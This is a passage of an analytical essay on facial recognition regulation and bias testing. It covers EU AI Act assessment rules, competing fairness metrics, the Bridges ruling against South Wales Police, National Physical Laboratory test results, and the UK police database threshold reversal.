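A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, even if the only user is an existing customer. The Act defines it as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If our company assessed its software for recorded video and then adapted it to live cameras, it would need a new assessment, but it wouldn't need one for changing the menu font.

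It is harder to say whether retraining counts as a substantial change. Suppose the company finds too many false matches among East Asian women and retrains the software to reduce them. Retraining could raise error rates for other groups, so a new assessment would be sensible, but its cost might discourage the company from fixing the problem. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes the provider described in the original technical file don't count as substantial. The company could therefore partly avoid this dilemma by describing its retraining procedure there, with error limits for each group that every new version must meet.

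Under Article 46, a market surveillance authority can allow a system to be used before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The provider or user must justify the request, and the authority may grant it only after concluding that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. The permission lasts for a limited period while the assessment goes ahead.

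In a justified emergency, the police can start using the system without permission, provided they request it without undue delay during or after use. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard all results. But discarding a result may not help much if officers have already used it to find and question someone.

### Standards and assessors are both late

In July 2026, providers had no harmonised standards to follow. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), an update from Denmark's standards organisation, gave the position of each draft on 10 July:

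| Standard | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Approved by member countries, publication expected that summer |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | In public consultation until 30 July |
| Computer vision (prEN 18281) | Consultation over, comments under review before a new vote |
| Bias (prEN 18283) | With the Commission, public consultation expected in September |
| Data quality and governance (prEN 18284) | With the Commission, public consultation expected in September |

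Article 9 leaves open how a provider should judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the risk management standard matters most for that question. After the consultation on the standard, the drafters still had to deal with comments and get the text approved and published, and the EU then had to cite it in the Official Journal.

The quality management standard is further along than the others, but it wouldn't let our company assess its own system. Article 43 makes self-assessment depend on standards for the requirements that apply to the system, such as risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight, whereas quality management is a separate duty of the provider. Unless the other standards are ready in time, or the Commission adopts common specifications, every new biometric system in the high-risk category will need a notified body.

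The notified bodies are late too, because member states have been slow to create their conformity assessment frameworks. The Omnibus added the list of codes that organisations must use when they apply for designation, with separate entries for remote identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. An organisation may assess only the types of system in its designation, so one that certifies medical devices can't assess face search systems unless it is designated for those as well. If both standards and qualified notified bodies are still missing in December 2027, our company won't be able to lawfully sell its new product to casinos, though competitors can keep selling models that were already on the market.

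Some companies may offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 in the meantime. This 2023 international standard covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for managing AI. An auditor can certify that a company has a procedure for assessing the impact of its products, keeps records and has managers review them. This is useful evidence, because a company without such procedures will probably miss risks. But the certificate applies to the organisation and doesn't cover the false match rate of a particular product. A company could follow its procedure, find that its software makes twenty times as many false matches for one group as for another, record that a manager accepted the difference, and keep its certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 also gives no presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because it isn't one of the Act's harmonised standards.

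### How to measure differences between groups

ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, is much closer to what an assessor of face search needs. It covers how to measure differences in a biometric system's performance between demographic groups. Testers report each group's false match rate and its false non-match rate, which is how often the software fails to match two pictures of the same person. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) explains that they also report the differences and ratios between groups. The standard doesn't prescribe a single measure of fairness.

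The standard recommends applying one match threshold to everybody. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) warns that researchers often pick the best threshold for each group separately, which makes a system look fairer than it is. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.60 the false match rate is 0.01% for one group and 0.10% for another. If raising the second group's threshold to 0.65 lowers its rate to 0.01%, the difference disappears from the results. But a casino has to use one threshold for everyone, and at 0.60 the second group's false match rate will be ten times the first's.

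The results also depend on the threshold the tester chooses. *A Study of Bias Estimation in Biometric Systems* varied the threshold to see how measures of gender and ethnic bias changed when the tester has only partial access to the system, as is common in certification. If customers can adjust the threshold, a fairness result at the factory setting is poor evidence of fairness at the setting they use. An assessor should test the full range customers can select, or the provider should restrict that range.

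### Why fairness is hard to certify

Even when everyone accepts the error rates, people can disagree about which of two products is fairer. The ratio divides the worst group's error rate by the best group's. The absolute gap subtracts the best group's rate from the worst group's. The worst-group rate ignores the other groups and reports only the highest error rate. In this invented example, each product searches for people who are not in the database, and the figures are false positive identification rates:

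| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Ratio | Absolute gap | Worst-group rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 3.0% | 4.0% | 1.3 | 1.0 point | 4.0% |
| Product B | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5.0 | 2.0 points | 2.5% |
| Product B after retraining | 0.1% | 1.0% | 10.0 | 0.9 points | 1.0% |

Product A is fairer than the original product B when measured by the ratio or the gap. But B has the lower worst-group rate and gives both groups fewer false matches, so an assessor who chose by the ratio would pick the product that is worse for both.

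Retraining cuts B's error rates for both groups by more than half. The gap and the worst-group rate both fall, but the ratio doubles because the error rate fell proportionally more for the group that already had the lower one. A company that had promised to reduce the ratio would have to report that its remedy had failed. The ratio is also unstable when errors are rare, and undefined when the best group has none.

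The error rate for the worst-affected group seems the best pass mark for false matches, because a wrongly identified person is no better off if the software also misidentifies many other people. The file should also include the ratio between groups' error rates. A product could meet the limit for its worst-affected group and still have an error rate ten times higher for that group than for another, which may be unlawful discrimination if the provider could easily have reduced the difference.

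Testers have many more measures to choose from, and in 2026 the testing company Fime and academic partners published a comparison of 19 of them under a range of real-world conditions. Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* reports that different measures can lead to different conclusions about a system. The right measure depends on the type of bias, and the study offers a framework for choosing one. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) makes the stronger claim that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias. The work is part of a certification project by Fime and the GREYC laboratory in Caen, which Sanon, Di Manno and colleagues present in *Biases evaluation for biometric system certification*.

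The choice of bias measure can change which product looks fairer, depending on how errors are spread across groups. Suppose one product has an error rate of 1% for nine groups and 2.5% for a tenth, while another has 1% for five groups and 2% for the other five. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rates are, is 0.45 points for the first product and 0.50 for the second, so the first looks slightly fairer. But the first looks less fair by the ratio of the highest error rate to the lowest, which is 2.5 for the first product and 2 for the second. An assessor worried about a very high error rate in one small group should use a measure that reacts more strongly to a single outlier than the standard deviation does.

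Fime sells testing services, so it benefits if customers believe that choosing a measure takes expertise. But *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), a separate study of face recognition with a similar title, also found that common measures give conflicting results for the same model. It proposes an index to measure the disagreement. In *Beyond base metric*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) point to a related choice that developers often overlook, which is how to combine the results for many overlapping groups, such as older women of a particular ethnicity, into one figure.

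A single score also has to weight false matches against misses. When police search for a suspect, a false match can put an innocent person under investigation. When a casino looks for people who barred themselves, a miss lets someone with a gambling problem back in. One score can't suit both customers, so a certificate that says only that a product is "fair" is close to meaningless. A more useful certificate would state the error rates for each group, the threshold, the size of the database and the limits the company set before the test.

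### The data that testers need

To compare error rates by ethnicity or disability, the company needs specially protected data about its test subjects, just as the hiring company needed such data to find people who stammer. Companies sometimes avoid asking for it by having software guess each person's group from a photograph. *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis* (Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2025) shows that an audit based on these guesses is only as reliable as the guesses, and that better guesses give less biased and less variable estimates of fairness.

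When software guesses which group people belong to, its mistakes can hide a difference in error rates between groups. Suppose two equally large groups have true error rates of 1% and 5%, and the software puts 10% of each group into the other. The measured rates are then 1.4% and 4.6%, so a fivefold difference looks about 3.3-fold. Disability is even harder to guess, since many disabilities don't show in a photograph.

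A new Article 4a in the Omnibus lets providers and deployers use such data to counter bias even if their AI isn't high-risk, as the Commission had proposed. The debate was mostly about how strict the conditions should be. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies recommended allowing this only where strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported. Parliament and the Council restored that condition after the Commission had proposed something broader, according to the law firm Cooley. A company must also pseudonymise the data, control who can see it and record why other data wouldn't be enough.

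A casino may use Article 4a to check whether its face search makes more errors about Black visitors, but it doesn't have to. Our company will have to look for bias and correct it once the high-risk rules apply, because the Act's separate data rules require providers to do so.

Two of the conditions could make good evidence harder to produce. A company must delete the data after correcting the bias, so it may have to recruit new people to check that the correction still works in the next version. The ban on passing the data to others is also hard to reconcile with notified bodies' right to examine test datasets, and a cautious company might show its assessor only summary tables. A company could probably avoid both problems by recruiting volunteers who explicitly consent to wider use and longer storage of their data, but finding enough of them in a small group is slow and expensive.

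### Should providers assess themselves?

The main objection to self-assessment is that the provider judges its own system and has the most to lose from an unfavourable result. Nobody else has to see the technical file before sale. If the provider chose the one fairness measure on which its product does well, or tested hardly anyone from the group at risk, an outsider might discover this only after people had been harmed. The EU's data protection bodies argued in 2021 that outside assessment should be the general rule for high-risk AI. The objection is stronger for biometrics because legislators singled out this area as needing outside checks, then let providers avoid them by following standards that may not contain any error limits.

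According to the Act's recitals, the role of organisations that certify products before sale should be limited at first because they have little experience with these kinds of risk. A weak outside assessment could be worse than none, because customers would trust the certificate. Providers also know their own systems best, and they remain responsible for what they sign. An authority can demand the technical file at any time, and a breach of a provider's duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The Commission can extend outside assessment to other areas if self-assessment fails to protect people, but it must consider whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

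The reply is fair for a transitional period, but the threat of fines works only if someone notices the problem. A person the software wrongly matches may never learn that a search took place, and one wrong match doesn't show that the software makes more errors for her group. Outside assessment also has a weakness, since a commercial notified body depends on fees from the companies it assesses and may add little if it only reads their documents.

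An independent test of each group's error rates on photographs the company has never seen would help most. This is practical for face recognition, where NIST already tests algorithms from many developers on the same images. But the Act doesn't require such a test. A notified body has to run its own tests only when it isn't satisfied with the company's.

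## South Wales Police: a court ruling on the duty to look for bias

The EU AI Act doesn't apply to British police, so a British force can use facial recognition without the Act's conformity assessment. But in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken a general equality law by never trying to find out whether its software was biased, even though nobody had shown that it was.

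The Court of Appeal's *R (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020) describes the force's facial recognition system. Officers mounted cameras on vans or poles at public events, and software from the Japanese company NEC compared each passing face with a watchlist made for the event. The lists held 400 to 800 people, including suspects, missing people and people of interest only for intelligence purposes. When the software found no match, it deleted the face data almost immediately. When it reported a match, an operator compared the two pictures, and officers approached the person only if the operator agreed. The force used the system about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces, nearly all belonging to people it had no interest in.

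Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, said the cameras had filmed him twice. The first time was on a shopping street in December 2017, when the system produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and the police made two arrests. The second was at a protest outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. One watchlist that day was of people police had arrested at the same event a year earlier. The system correctly recognised one of them, a woman with a conviction for a false bomb report, and the police took no further action.

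The High Court dismissed his claim in 2019. He appealed on five grounds and won on three:

| Ground | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No clear legal basis for interfering with private life | Won | Officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras |
| The two uses were disproportionate | Lost | The effect on Bridges was negligible, and it did not become weightier because other people experienced it too |
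| Inadequate data protection impact assessment | Won | The force had wrongly assumed that its use complied with the right to private life |
| Inadequate data protection policy document | Lost | The High Court could leave the force to revise the document under new official guidance |
| Breach of the public sector equality duty | Won | The force had not done all it reasonably could to find out about racial or sex bias |

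The court declared the force's use unlawful but didn't ban the technology.

### The equality duty

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between people who share a protected characteristic and people who don't. To win under the Act's separate ban on discrimination, a claimant has to show that discrimination happened, but an authority can breach the duty just by failing to consider the possibility. Parliament introduced the duty, at first only for race, after the 1999 inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, found institutional racism in the police.

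Earlier cases had established that an authority must consider a policy's effects on equality before adopting it and keep considering them afterwards, and that it can't delegate this duty. It must also obtain any relevant information it lacks. But once it has rigorously considered the effects, it can decide for itself how much weight to give them.

### Why the force's evidence was not enough

South Wales Police wrote an equality assessment in April 2017, found nothing that seemed to need investigation, and never wrote another. The High Court thought this was adequate because there was no firm evidence that NEC's software was biased. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the purpose of the duty is to stop authorities from overlooking such evidence.

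One of the force's officers, Dominic Edgell, had reviewed 290 alerts from about a year of use, of which 208 were false. People he classed as white north European accounted for 98.5% of the false alerts and 98% of the correct ones, and he concluded that he had seen no bias. But he had counted only people who triggered an alert, and an error rate also depends on how many people passed without triggering one. About three of the false alerts were for people of other backgrounds. If people of other backgrounds made up 10% of the crowd, their share of the false alerts was far below their share of the crowd, but if they made up 0.5%, it was three times as high. The force couldn't find out the makeup of the crowd because the system had deleted the data of everyone who didn't trigger an alert. The deletion protected people's privacy, but it meant the force needed a separate test to check for bias.

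The figures by sex were just as hard to interpret. Of the alerts for women, 82% were false, compared with 66% for men. The gap might reflect a bias, or only that the watchlists held few women for the system to recognise correctly. Some of the false alerts for women also involved just two people, whose features were so generic that they matched many faces.

The force also relied on its supplier. Paul Roberts, who worked for an NEC subsidiary, testified that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but that the details were commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who testified for Bridges, replied that this wasn't enough to rule out bias, though he admitted he couldn't say whether the software was biased.

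The judges didn't decide which of the two experts was right. They noted that the force had obtained Roberts's statement only in response to the lawsuit, and had never checked for bias itself or through an independent body. NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but it did not relieve the force of its own duty to look for bias.

The argument about training data was also somewhat irrelevant. Balanced training data doesn't guarantee equal error rates, and a tester can measure those rates without seeing the data, by running the software on volunteers who have stated their race and sex.

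The High Court had been impressed that officers reviewed every match, but the Court of Appeal wasn't. A force can't learn whether its software is biased by reviewing matches, and people make mistakes too, particularly when they identify strangers. The High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) describes a later example from London. In February 2024, a Metropolitan Police system matched Thompson, a Black community worker, with a picture of his brother. Officers stopped and questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints.

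South Wales Police was still only trialling the technology, but this didn't help its case either. The judges thought gathering information about bias was, if anything, more important before or during such a trial.

### What the ruling requires

A force has to take reasonable steps to find out whether its software has a racial or sex bias, both before and during its use. The court didn't prescribe the steps. South Wales Police could have asked NEC for error rates by group, commissioned an independent test and then revised its 2017 assessment.

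The ruling requires police forces to look for bias, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate or a maximum gap between groups. The judges called the duty one of "process and not outcome" and referred to "unacceptable bias" without saying how much bias that would be. If a force commissions a good test, learns that false alerts are twice as common for Black women as for white men, considers this carefully and uses the system anyway, it has probably complied with the duty. It might still lose a discrimination claim, in which its own test would be the claimant's best evidence.

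### The 2023 test

The two forces later had the National Physical Laboratory run the kind of test South Wales Police had lacked. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested the NEC algorithm that both forces were using by then. In July and August 2022, 405 volunteers walked past the cameras a total of about 4,000 times during five real deployments in London and Cardiff. Most were extras from acting agencies, and some were police cadets as young as 12.

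The laboratory later ran the recorded video against about 178,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men. This list was about 20 times the size of any watchlist the police had used, so rare errors occurred often enough to count. Mansfield added the volunteers' photographs to the list to measure how often the system found the right person.

These were the results with the same face detection settings throughout:

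| Match threshold | True positive identification rate | False positive identification rate | Asian people falsely matched | Black people falsely matched | White people falsely matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 (default) | 85% | 0.25% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

White volunteers made 45% of the walks, Black volunteers 29% and Asian volunteers 26%. At a match threshold of 0.56, the excess of false matches among Black people was statistically significant.

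When Mansfield loosened the face detection settings slightly, the system found 89% of people at the default threshold. It also falsely matched seven volunteers, four of them Asian and three Black, for a false positive rate of 0.30%. Because a rate this low is roughly proportional to the size of the watchlist, Mansfield divided it by 17.8 to estimate the rate for a list of 10,000, close to the size the Metropolitan Police (the Met) had been using. That gives about 1 in 6,000, or around five false alerts on a day when 30,000 people pass.

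He also used the volunteers' still photographs to estimate separate rates for a list of that size. At 0.60, the rates were 1 in 4,300 for Black men, 1 in 4,600 for Asian men, 1 in 4,700 for Black women, and below 1 in 10,000 for everyone else. At 0.56, the rate was 1 in 920 for Black women and 1 in 5,800 for white men.

Groups differed less in how often the system missed them. At a threshold of 0.60, it found 91% of Asian, 89% of white and 86% of Black volunteers. Black women had the lowest rate, 83%, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The system also found only 84% of people under 21. Most of them were cadets who came on the busiest day, when taller people blocked the camera's view of shorter ones. This blocking could matter a lot if the police are looking for a missing child in a crowd.

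### Did the test show that the system was unbiased?

Mansfield described the system as equitable at thresholds of 0.60 and above. The police summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, was fairly careful and mentioned "settings" at which differences between groups weren't statistically significant. According to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*, the Met went further in public and claimed its system was free of bias. Pete Fussey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, objected that seven false matches were a "weak statistical basis" for such a claim.

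Fussey is right about this, because under Mansfield's criteria a system could count as equitable if the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. The fewer errors a test produces, the harder it is to detect a real difference, so a small test can be easier to pass than a large one. The counts were also unstable, as the small change in face detection settings moved them from two Asian and four Black people to four Asian and three Black people.

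None of the seven was white, either. If the false matches had been distributed randomly among the volunteers, that would have happened about 2% of the time. This doesn't prove that the system was biased at 0.60, because searching a set of results for patterns will often turn one up. But the same pattern was clear at 0.56, which makes chance a less convincing explanation.

Mansfield tested 0.64, the threshold the Met uses, and found no false matches. Fussey's other complaint, that the study hadn't assessed false matches at this threshold, was therefore wrong. The result is good evidence that false matches are rare at 0.64, but it can't show whether the rate differs between groups, because there were no false matches to compare.

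The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch (2023) also overstated its case when it wrote that the study confirmed significant race and sex biases. The study supports the claim about race at low thresholds, but at a threshold of 0.56 the system falsely matched similar numbers of women (16) and men (17). Mansfield's evidence to MPs, quoted in Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*, was more accurate. He said the system shows a bias against Black people at "low and easy thresholds", which he believed the police didn't use. At higher thresholds, the test produced too few errors to show whether the system was biased.

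### False alerts in live use

Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Met's system wrongly flagged ten people, eight of them Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Police arrested none of the ten and didn't stop four of them. Big Brother Watch (2025) counted over three million people passing the cameras that year, so the system wrongly flagged roughly one in 300,000.

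The eight out of ten figure is open to the same objection as Edgell's figures, since nobody knows how many of the passers-by were Black, but it is much harder to explain away. Even if 40% of the passers-by had been Black, well above the Black share of London's population, a result of eight or more out of ten would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

The algorithm might be the cause, or the watchlists might have contained many Black people, which would give a Black passer-by more chances to resemble someone on them. An innocent person whom officers stop is no better off in the second case, but the remedy would be different, because retraining the algorithm wouldn't change who is on the list.

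### Harms that accuracy can't remedy

Critics of live facial recognition argue that serious harms would remain even if the software never made a mistake. Error-free software would have prevented the ten false alerts, and officers wouldn't have stopped Thompson. But Tyler Dadge, a PhD researcher, responded to the 2023 test in *Facial recognition policing* by arguing that accuracy was only one issue among many.

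One of those harms is that people may stay away from protests. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch and Thompson's fellow claimant, argued that the cameras risk a "chilling effect" on demonstrations. Fussey and a colleague, Dr Murray, reviewed the Met's early trials and objected that officers had treated people who avoided the cameras as suspicious. According to The Justice Gap, they were concerned about "surveillance creep" because the police had arrested some of these people for offences more minor than those that justified the trial.

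The police could also aim an accurate system mainly at poor or minority districts. Suppose two districts each have 100 residents wanted for minor offences, such as missing a court date. If the police put cameras only in the poorer district and half of its wanted residents walk past them, the police arrest 50 people there and none in the other district, even though the system made no errors.

The usual reply is that the law already restricts such uses, because the police must have a good reason to use the cameras, keep the intrusion proportionate and follow rules on watchlists and places. The Met's 2024 policy allows live facial recognition only at hotspots for crime or missing people, for protective security (at major events, for example), or when intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be at a particular place. It sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior officers to authorise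 and oversee each use. The police must also assess whether each use is proportionate, including whether it might deter lawful protest. In April 2026 the High Court rejected Thompson and Carlo's challenge, ruling that this policy adequately limited officers' discretion.

The ruling is limited in scope. The claimants didn't argue that the policy was disproportionate or breached the equality duty, and the judges described the risk of racial discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, also notes that the challenge's narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported that an appeal was planned.

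Still, the reply has some force even when the system is perfectly accurate, because none of these limits depends on error rates. If the watchlist in the example contained only people wanted for serious violence, the police would no longer arrest 50 people for missing court dates. And if they placed the cameras where violence was most common, the residents of the poorer district would benefit most from the arrests. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the cameras led to 962 arrests in a year, and that over a quarter of these were of people involved in violence against women and girls.

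If the police identify hotspots by counting arrests, the 50 arrests in the poorer district will make it look more criminal the following year and seem to justify more cameras. If they count victims' reports instead, this feedback is much weaker, though some victims don't report crimes.

The limits work less well for protest. At the defence exhibition, the police had put people on a watchlist because of arrests at the previous year's event, and a perfectly accurate system would have recognised every one of them who passed. Someone in that position might sensibly stay at home, and greater accuracy gives them more reason to. A rule against such watchlists would help only if protesters believed the police followed it. They can't easily check, since the police may refuse to confirm or deny who is on a list.

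The Court of Appeal's reasoning on proportionality also fits this harm badly. The judges held that a negligible effect on one person doesn't carry more weight because others experience it too. That seems right for shoppers who walk past a camera and forget about it. But if each of 1,000 people becomes 5% less likely to join a demonstration, about 50 fewer people will attend, even though the effect on each person is small. The judges did accept that a court might weigh the effects on everyone if someone challenged a general policy rather than two particular deployments.

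A force that wants to show these risks are acceptable therefore needs evidence other than error rates, such as where it puts the cameras and what it arrests people for. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that over 470,000 people passed fixed cameras in a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, which led to 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. That might be justified if most of the arrests were for serious violence, but not if most were for minor offences. In November 2026 the government proposed a law that would create an independent watchdog, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

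The equality duty also covers the choice of where to put cameras. In August 2025 the Met used them at the Notting Hill Carnival, which celebrates African-Caribbean culture. Eleven campaign groups had written to ask it not to, warning that this would worsen concerns about racial discrimination (Statewatch, *Facial recognition cameras too racially biased to use at Notting Hill carnival*, 2025). The Met argued that it needed the cameras to catch dangerous people, and there had been two murders and seven other stabbings at the previous year's carnival. A proper equality assessment would have to consider both arguments, even if the software made no errors. But poverty isn't a protected characteristic, so the duty wouldn't require a force to consider whether it was concentrating its cameras in poor districts, unless this also affected a protected group.

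## The UK Police National Database: a remedy adopted and then withdrawn

In September 2024, police chiefs across the UK learned that the facial recognition software they use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database had shown bias in a test. It returned more wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The chiefs ordered a higher match threshold, which significantly reduced the bias, but they withdrew the order a month later because searches were returning far fewer possible suspects.

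The photographs are in the Police National Database, which forces across the UK share. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, the database holds about 19 million images, and police run around 25,000 face searches a month. Cognitec, a German company, supplies the search software.

### How the laboratory tested the software

The Home Office commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory, whose published report is dated October 2025. The laboratory reused pictures of 401 volunteers from Mansfield's study of live cameras. The volunteers had posed for police-style custody photographs, taken selfies, and let staff photograph them indoors and outdoors with a smartphone and ordinary cameras.

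The laboratory searched for these pictures in a database of about 180,000 images, nearly all custody photographs from the same study. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer. In 3,914 it didn't, so any match was false.

Without a threshold, the right photograph came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. With a threshold, the results differed much more between groups:

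| Group | False positive rate at 0.8 | False positive rate at 0.9 | Right person found at 0.8 | Right person found at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 0% | 99.0% | 91.9% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 0% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 0% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 0% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 0% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
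| White men | 0.0% | 0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |

At a threshold of 0.8, about 9.9% of searches for Black women who weren't in the database returned a false match, compared with about 0.1% for white women. The rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so the combined rate for Black people (5.5%) understates the rate for Black women. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for people aged 42 or over (0.1%).

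The hundredfold difference between Black and white women isn't precise. The white women's rate probably comes from a single false match, so the true ratio could easily be several times higher or lower. The Black women's rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points, but even the low end of that range, 5%, would be far above the rate for any white group.

### What a higher threshold costs

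Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false matches for every group. But it also made the software miss more people who were in the database, and created large differences between groups in how often this happened. Out of 1,000 searches for Black men, it found the right person 830 times, down from 989. For white men the number fell from 988 to 905, and for Asian men only from 996 to 990.

The police could have used a setting of 0.85 instead of either of these two. At 0.85, false positives fell to 12 per 1,000 searches for Black women and 4 per 1,000 for Asian men, with none for the other four groups. The software still found 953 out of 1,000 Black men. Moving to 0.85 removes almost nine-tenths of the false positives for Black women, and it adds less than a quarter as many missed Black men as moving to 0.9.

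These numbers won't carry over exactly to police work. The police database is about a hundred times larger than the one in the test. The pictures police submit are also often much worse than the volunteers' photographs, which changes the scores of both right and wrong matches. The test is better evidence about which groups are most at risk than about how many false matches police get.

The Home Office and the police chiefs have refused to say what threshold forces use, but the Home Office says in the summary that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's test, it did so in an average of 97.4% of searches at 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.8, so the operational setting is probably about 0.8 or lower. If forces use 0.75, the relevant false positive rates from the test are 38.5% for Black women and 1.6% for white men.

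### Who bears the false matches

A false match puts an uninvolved person in the database at risk, and that person usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the crime scene picture. A group's share of the false matches therefore depends on how often police search for members of that group, as well as on the software.

The National Physical Laboratory illustrated this by reweighting its results at a threshold of 0.7. In one version, police search equally often for each of the six groups. In another, their searches follow the pattern of arrests in England and Wales:

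| Group | Share of arrests | Share of top false candidates, equal searches | Share of top false candidates, searches follow arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 20% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 37% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 8% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 4% | 29% |

White men's share of the false candidates rises from 4% to 29%, although the software is the same. The laboratory concludes that the mix of people police search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias. But that bias is still visible in the last column, where Asian men make up 7% of arrests and 27% of the false candidates.

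The conclusion also depends on the threshold. If we combine the arrest figures with the error rates at a threshold of 0.8, about 550 of every 100,000 searches for people who aren't in the database would produce a false match. Around 380 of those would be searches for Asian men and 100 for Black women. About 69,000 of the 100,000 searches would be for white men, but almost none of these would produce a false match. The 380 is a rough figure because the error rate for Asian men comes from only 45 volunteers, but at this threshold the algorithm clearly matters more than the mix of people searched for.

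Better software therefore wouldn't equalise the risk completely. If a force mostly submits pictures of young Asian men, for example, young Asian men in the database will get most of the false matches even from an algorithm that treats every group alike.

### Three ways to count as equitable

Under the laboratory's criteria, a system counts as equitable if it meets any one of three conditions. Its performance doesn't differ between groups, or the difference isn't statistically significant, or the difference is inconsequential for the people concerned in real use. The laboratory doesn't give an overall verdict on the Cognitec software, but its figures allow a fairly clear answer for most cases:

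| Condition | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No difference between groups | Not met | Met for false matches, not met for misses |
| No statistically significant difference | Not met | Met for false matches, not met for misses |
| No difference that matters to the people concerned | Depends on what officers do with a false match | Met for false matches, arguable for misses |

At 0.9 the software found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people, and these differences were statistically significant. It is harder to say whether they matter. The person a search fails to find is often a suspect, who is hardly worse off for it. But police also use the database to identify missing people, and a missing Black man is worse off if the search is less likely to find him. The condition also leaves out crime victims, who may suffer most when a search fails.

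As in Mansfield's study, the significance condition is easier to meet when there are few errors. At 0.85, all the false matches came from searches for Black women and Asian men, but there were too few for the laboratory to call the difference statistically significant.

Asking whether a difference matters to the people concerned seems the most sensible of the three conditions, but the test can't show whether it does at 0.8. A stranger on a candidate list comes to no harm if an officer looks at the photograph and rejects it, but may otherwise spend a night in a cell. The laboratory tested only the software and explicitly excluded the officers' review.

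### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

The Home Office had reason to suspect a problem well before the laboratory's test. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office's own tests in 2022 found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. Those tests followed an upgrade that increased the number of correct matches sevenfold.

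The laboratory gave the Home Office draft findings in March 2024, according to a minister's answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026) page. Police chiefs heard about them in September. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, then ordered the higher threshold, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the NPCC reversed the decision in October. Ministers first learned of the bias that month.

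The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, and the Home Office published it on 4 December. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had found out only the week before, about 20 months after the Home Office received the draft. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. She also referred to "historical bias", although police were still using the algorithm.

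When the Home Office published the results, it announced that it and the police had acted on them. It had bought a new algorithm, which it planned to try out in 2026, and the police had reissued their training and guidance and updated their equality assessments. Its summary did not mention that the police had raised the threshold and then lowered it again. Wilding and Boffey, who had seen NPCC documents, made this public the following week.

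### Was the reversal justified?

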